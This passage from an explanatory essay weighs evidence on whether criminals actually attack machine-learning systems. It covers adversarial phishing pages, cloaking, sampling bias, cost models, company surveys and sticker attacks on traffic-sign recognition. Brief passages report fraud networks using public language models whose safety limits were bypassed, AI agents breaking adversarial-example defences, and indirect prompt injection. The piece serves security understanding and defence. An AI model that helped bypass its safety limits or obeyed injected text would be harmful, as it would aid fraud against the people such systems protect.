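The numbers add up to 147, so some pages combined several methods. Anyone with basic image-editing software could make most of these changes. The changes misled the part of the detector that compares appearance, but other parts still identified the pages as phishing. The pages are therefore evidence of attempts and not of successful fraud.

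Two later studies tested whether such pages still deceive people. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested 126 people, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) tested 470. In the larger study, most altered pages deceived people about as well as unaltered ones, so attackers lose little by blurring a logo. Spelling mistakes did make some altered pages easier to recognise.

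Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to examine whole systems instead of isolated models and to consider the resources an attack requires. Others had made parts of this case before. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) pointed out that adversarial examples are only one of attackers' methods, and *SpacePhish* (2022) argued that real attackers try to evade a detector only when it is worthwhile. Simple methods can be very effective. In a test reported in *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues reduced detection from 100 percent to zero by delaying the appearance of parts of a phishing page.

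### What the sample could have missed

The 100 pages don't show that criminals never use gradients, because the sample included only pages the detector was unsure about. A well-optimised page would have made the detector confident that it was harmless, so it would not have been in the sample. The sample could also have missed optimised pages by chance. If 3 percent of the uncertain pages had been optimised, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

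In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer and that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. To examine the linked pages, the researchers had to build software that could overcome cloaking, which means showing harmless content to security scanners and the real page to victims. Criminals can use cloaking without knowing a detector's learned rule, because the detector never receives the harmful page. This sample also leaves out messages that nobody recognised as phishing.

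*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues in saying that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide a network intrusion. It adds little new evidence but gives good reasons why the attack would be difficult. Outsiders can't see the detector's gradients or submit test traffic and see the results, and the features of network traffic are closely linked.

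Criminals don't publish their methods, and banks keep cases of evasion private, so the public record contains mainly offenders who were caught. Suppose police catch 10 percent of 1,000 crude attackers but only 2 percent of 50 skilled ones. The record will then contain 100 crude attackers and one skilled one, so skilled attackers will make up about 1 percent of the record but nearly 5 percent of all attackers. One careless application exposed the Amsterdam man, and a more careful offender might still be unknown.

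An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. In their Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues assume that such an attacker would follow much the same procedure as theirs, but would try random changes and keep the best one. In the Android tests described earlier, even random choices got most of the malware past the detectors. Customers of a service such as AVCheck can search by trial and error without knowing the mathematics.

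### Whether AI makes optimised attacks cheaper

Let N be the number of attacks a criminal makes in a year, v the profit from each success, p₀ the success rate with simple methods and p₁ the rate with optimisation. Optimisation is worthwhile if its yearly cost K is low enough:

K < N × v × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a gang publishes 200 phishing pages a year and earns 300 euros from each one that gets through. Pages with blurred logos get through 30 percent of the time, and optimised pages would get through 50 percent. Optimisation would bring in another 12,000 euros a year, too little to pay a specialist's 40,000-euro salary. It would easily pay for an AI subscription at 240 euros a year, if the AI could do the specialist's work.

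In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested how well AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75 percent of the defences written as exercises for students but only 13 percent of those in real research code, which is less tidy. The models tested are well over a year old, so current ones would probably do better. The agents had the defence's code, which a thief attacking a bank normally wouldn't have.

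Clear evidence shows that criminals use AI, but mostly for purposes other than attacking learned systems. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraud networks that use AI to write code and telephone scripts, impersonate bank staff and run voice bots that select promising victims. Many rely on public language models whose safety limits they have bypassed. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), which covers its separate catalogue of conventional attacks, lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in October. Neither source describes a criminal using AI to calculate an input that misleads a learned detector.

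### What police and companies report

Europol's warnings about AI give little evidence of how often criminals attack learned systems. In March 2025, Europol said that AI was "turbocharging" organised crime (Corder, 2025), but it was referring mainly to criminals' use of AI as a tool. In its 2026 assessment, it expects human error and the manipulation of people to remain the weakest links, even as criminals look for ways around face and fingerprint checks. It also says that fast sign-up at app-based banks puts pressure on identity checks.

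The 2026 assessment draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations in 2025. Most of that intelligence is qualitative, so the assessment can describe methods but not measure how common they are. It is also inconsistent about AI agents. One chapter calls their use in crime a developing trend, while the outlook says criminals have already begun using agents that can carry out an entire crime with little human involvement.

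Surveys of companies ask more directly about attacks on models, but they disagree widely.

| Survey | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* | 28 organisations | 25 lacked suitable tools to protect their models |
| *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) | 15 interviews | Practitioners often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems |
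| *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) | 271 practitioners | Researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than companies give them |
| HiddenLayer (2024), *AI Threat Landscape Report* | 150 security and data science managers | 77 percent reported a breach of their AI in the past year |

Kumar and colleagues interviewed organisations, which most often named poisoning as the attack that would harm them most. This ranking reflects what the organisations feared, and may have been partly influenced by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write racist messages in 2016.

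HiddenLayer's figure is hard to reconcile with the incident collections. It implies that about 115 respondents had a breach in a single year, more than three times the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues could find. Companies do keep incidents secret, but a "breach" can also include a data leak or a stolen password unrelated to a model's errors. If practitioners confuse such breaches with attacks that exploit those errors, as the interviews suggest, a survey that doesn't define its terms carefully will count both. HiddenLayer also sells protection for AI models, and its researchers carried out two of the eight ATLAS exercises described above.

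### Forecasts from 2018 to 2020

Predictions that criminals would use AI have been more accurate than predictions that they would attack it. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected that, over about the next five years, AI would make attacks cheaper, better targeted and harder to trace. Europol now describes fraud of this kind. They also expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems through adversarial examples and poisoned data. Offenders have exploited such weaknesses, but the documented cases mostly involve simpler methods, such as editing a selfie or spreading out fake plays.

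In November 2020 Europol, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and Trend Micro published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. They predicted more convincing large-scale manipulation of people, evasion of face and voice recognition, and "data pollution" that exploits blind spots in detection rules. The first two have happened, but some of the predicted crimes were already under way when the report came out. The Shanghai pair had been getting past face checks since 2018, and spammers had tried to retrain Gmail's filter in 2017.

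The 2020 report was most accurate about tools already for sale. It described a bot that posed as several Spotify listeners, used proxies to hide its location and mixed in other songs to imitate human taste. Michael Smith was running a similar operation at the time.

In 2019, the research company Gartner predicted that 30 percent of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Nobody can check this forecast, because the term "AI cyberattack" has no agreed definition and nobody has counted all such attacks.

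Neither the 2018 report nor the 2020 report predicted indirect prompt injection, which researchers first described after companies had begun connecting language models to outside text. It now accounts for many of the observed attempts against learned systems. It also fits the cost argument, since an attacker only has to write a sentence.

### Road signs and driverless cars

The 2018 report also warned that attackers might make driverless cars crash. That year Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, in which a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made a model classify it as a speed limit sign. In video from a moving car, the model misclassified 84.8 percent of the frames. The researchers had trained the model themselves, and it did not control the car.

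Other tests used commercial vehicles. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on a road and got a Tesla's driver-assistance system to steer towards the opposite lane. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85, and the car began to speed up.

Results from one model often don't carry over to others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on several commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One reason is that many cars remember a sign after recognising it once, so a single correct reading can defeat the attack. Suppose a sticker hides a sign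 in 84.8 percent of frames and the car records 30 frames as it approaches. If the errors were independent, the sign would stay hidden in all 30 only 0.7 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

There is no publicly documented case of a criminal making money by misleading a car's learned system. The closest real interference was a 2023 protest in San Francisco, where activists stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, a method that required no research into the cars' models.

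The lack of cases probably reflects low profit more than difficulty. Altering a road sign may cause a crash, but a crash earns the attacker nothing without a further scheme, such as extortion or a false insurance claim. Car thieves have easier methods, such as relaying the signal from an owner's key. A robber who wants to stop a driverless lorry can stand in front of it or block the road with another vehicle. The lorry's software would be right to stop, so better obstacle recognition would not prevent the robbery.
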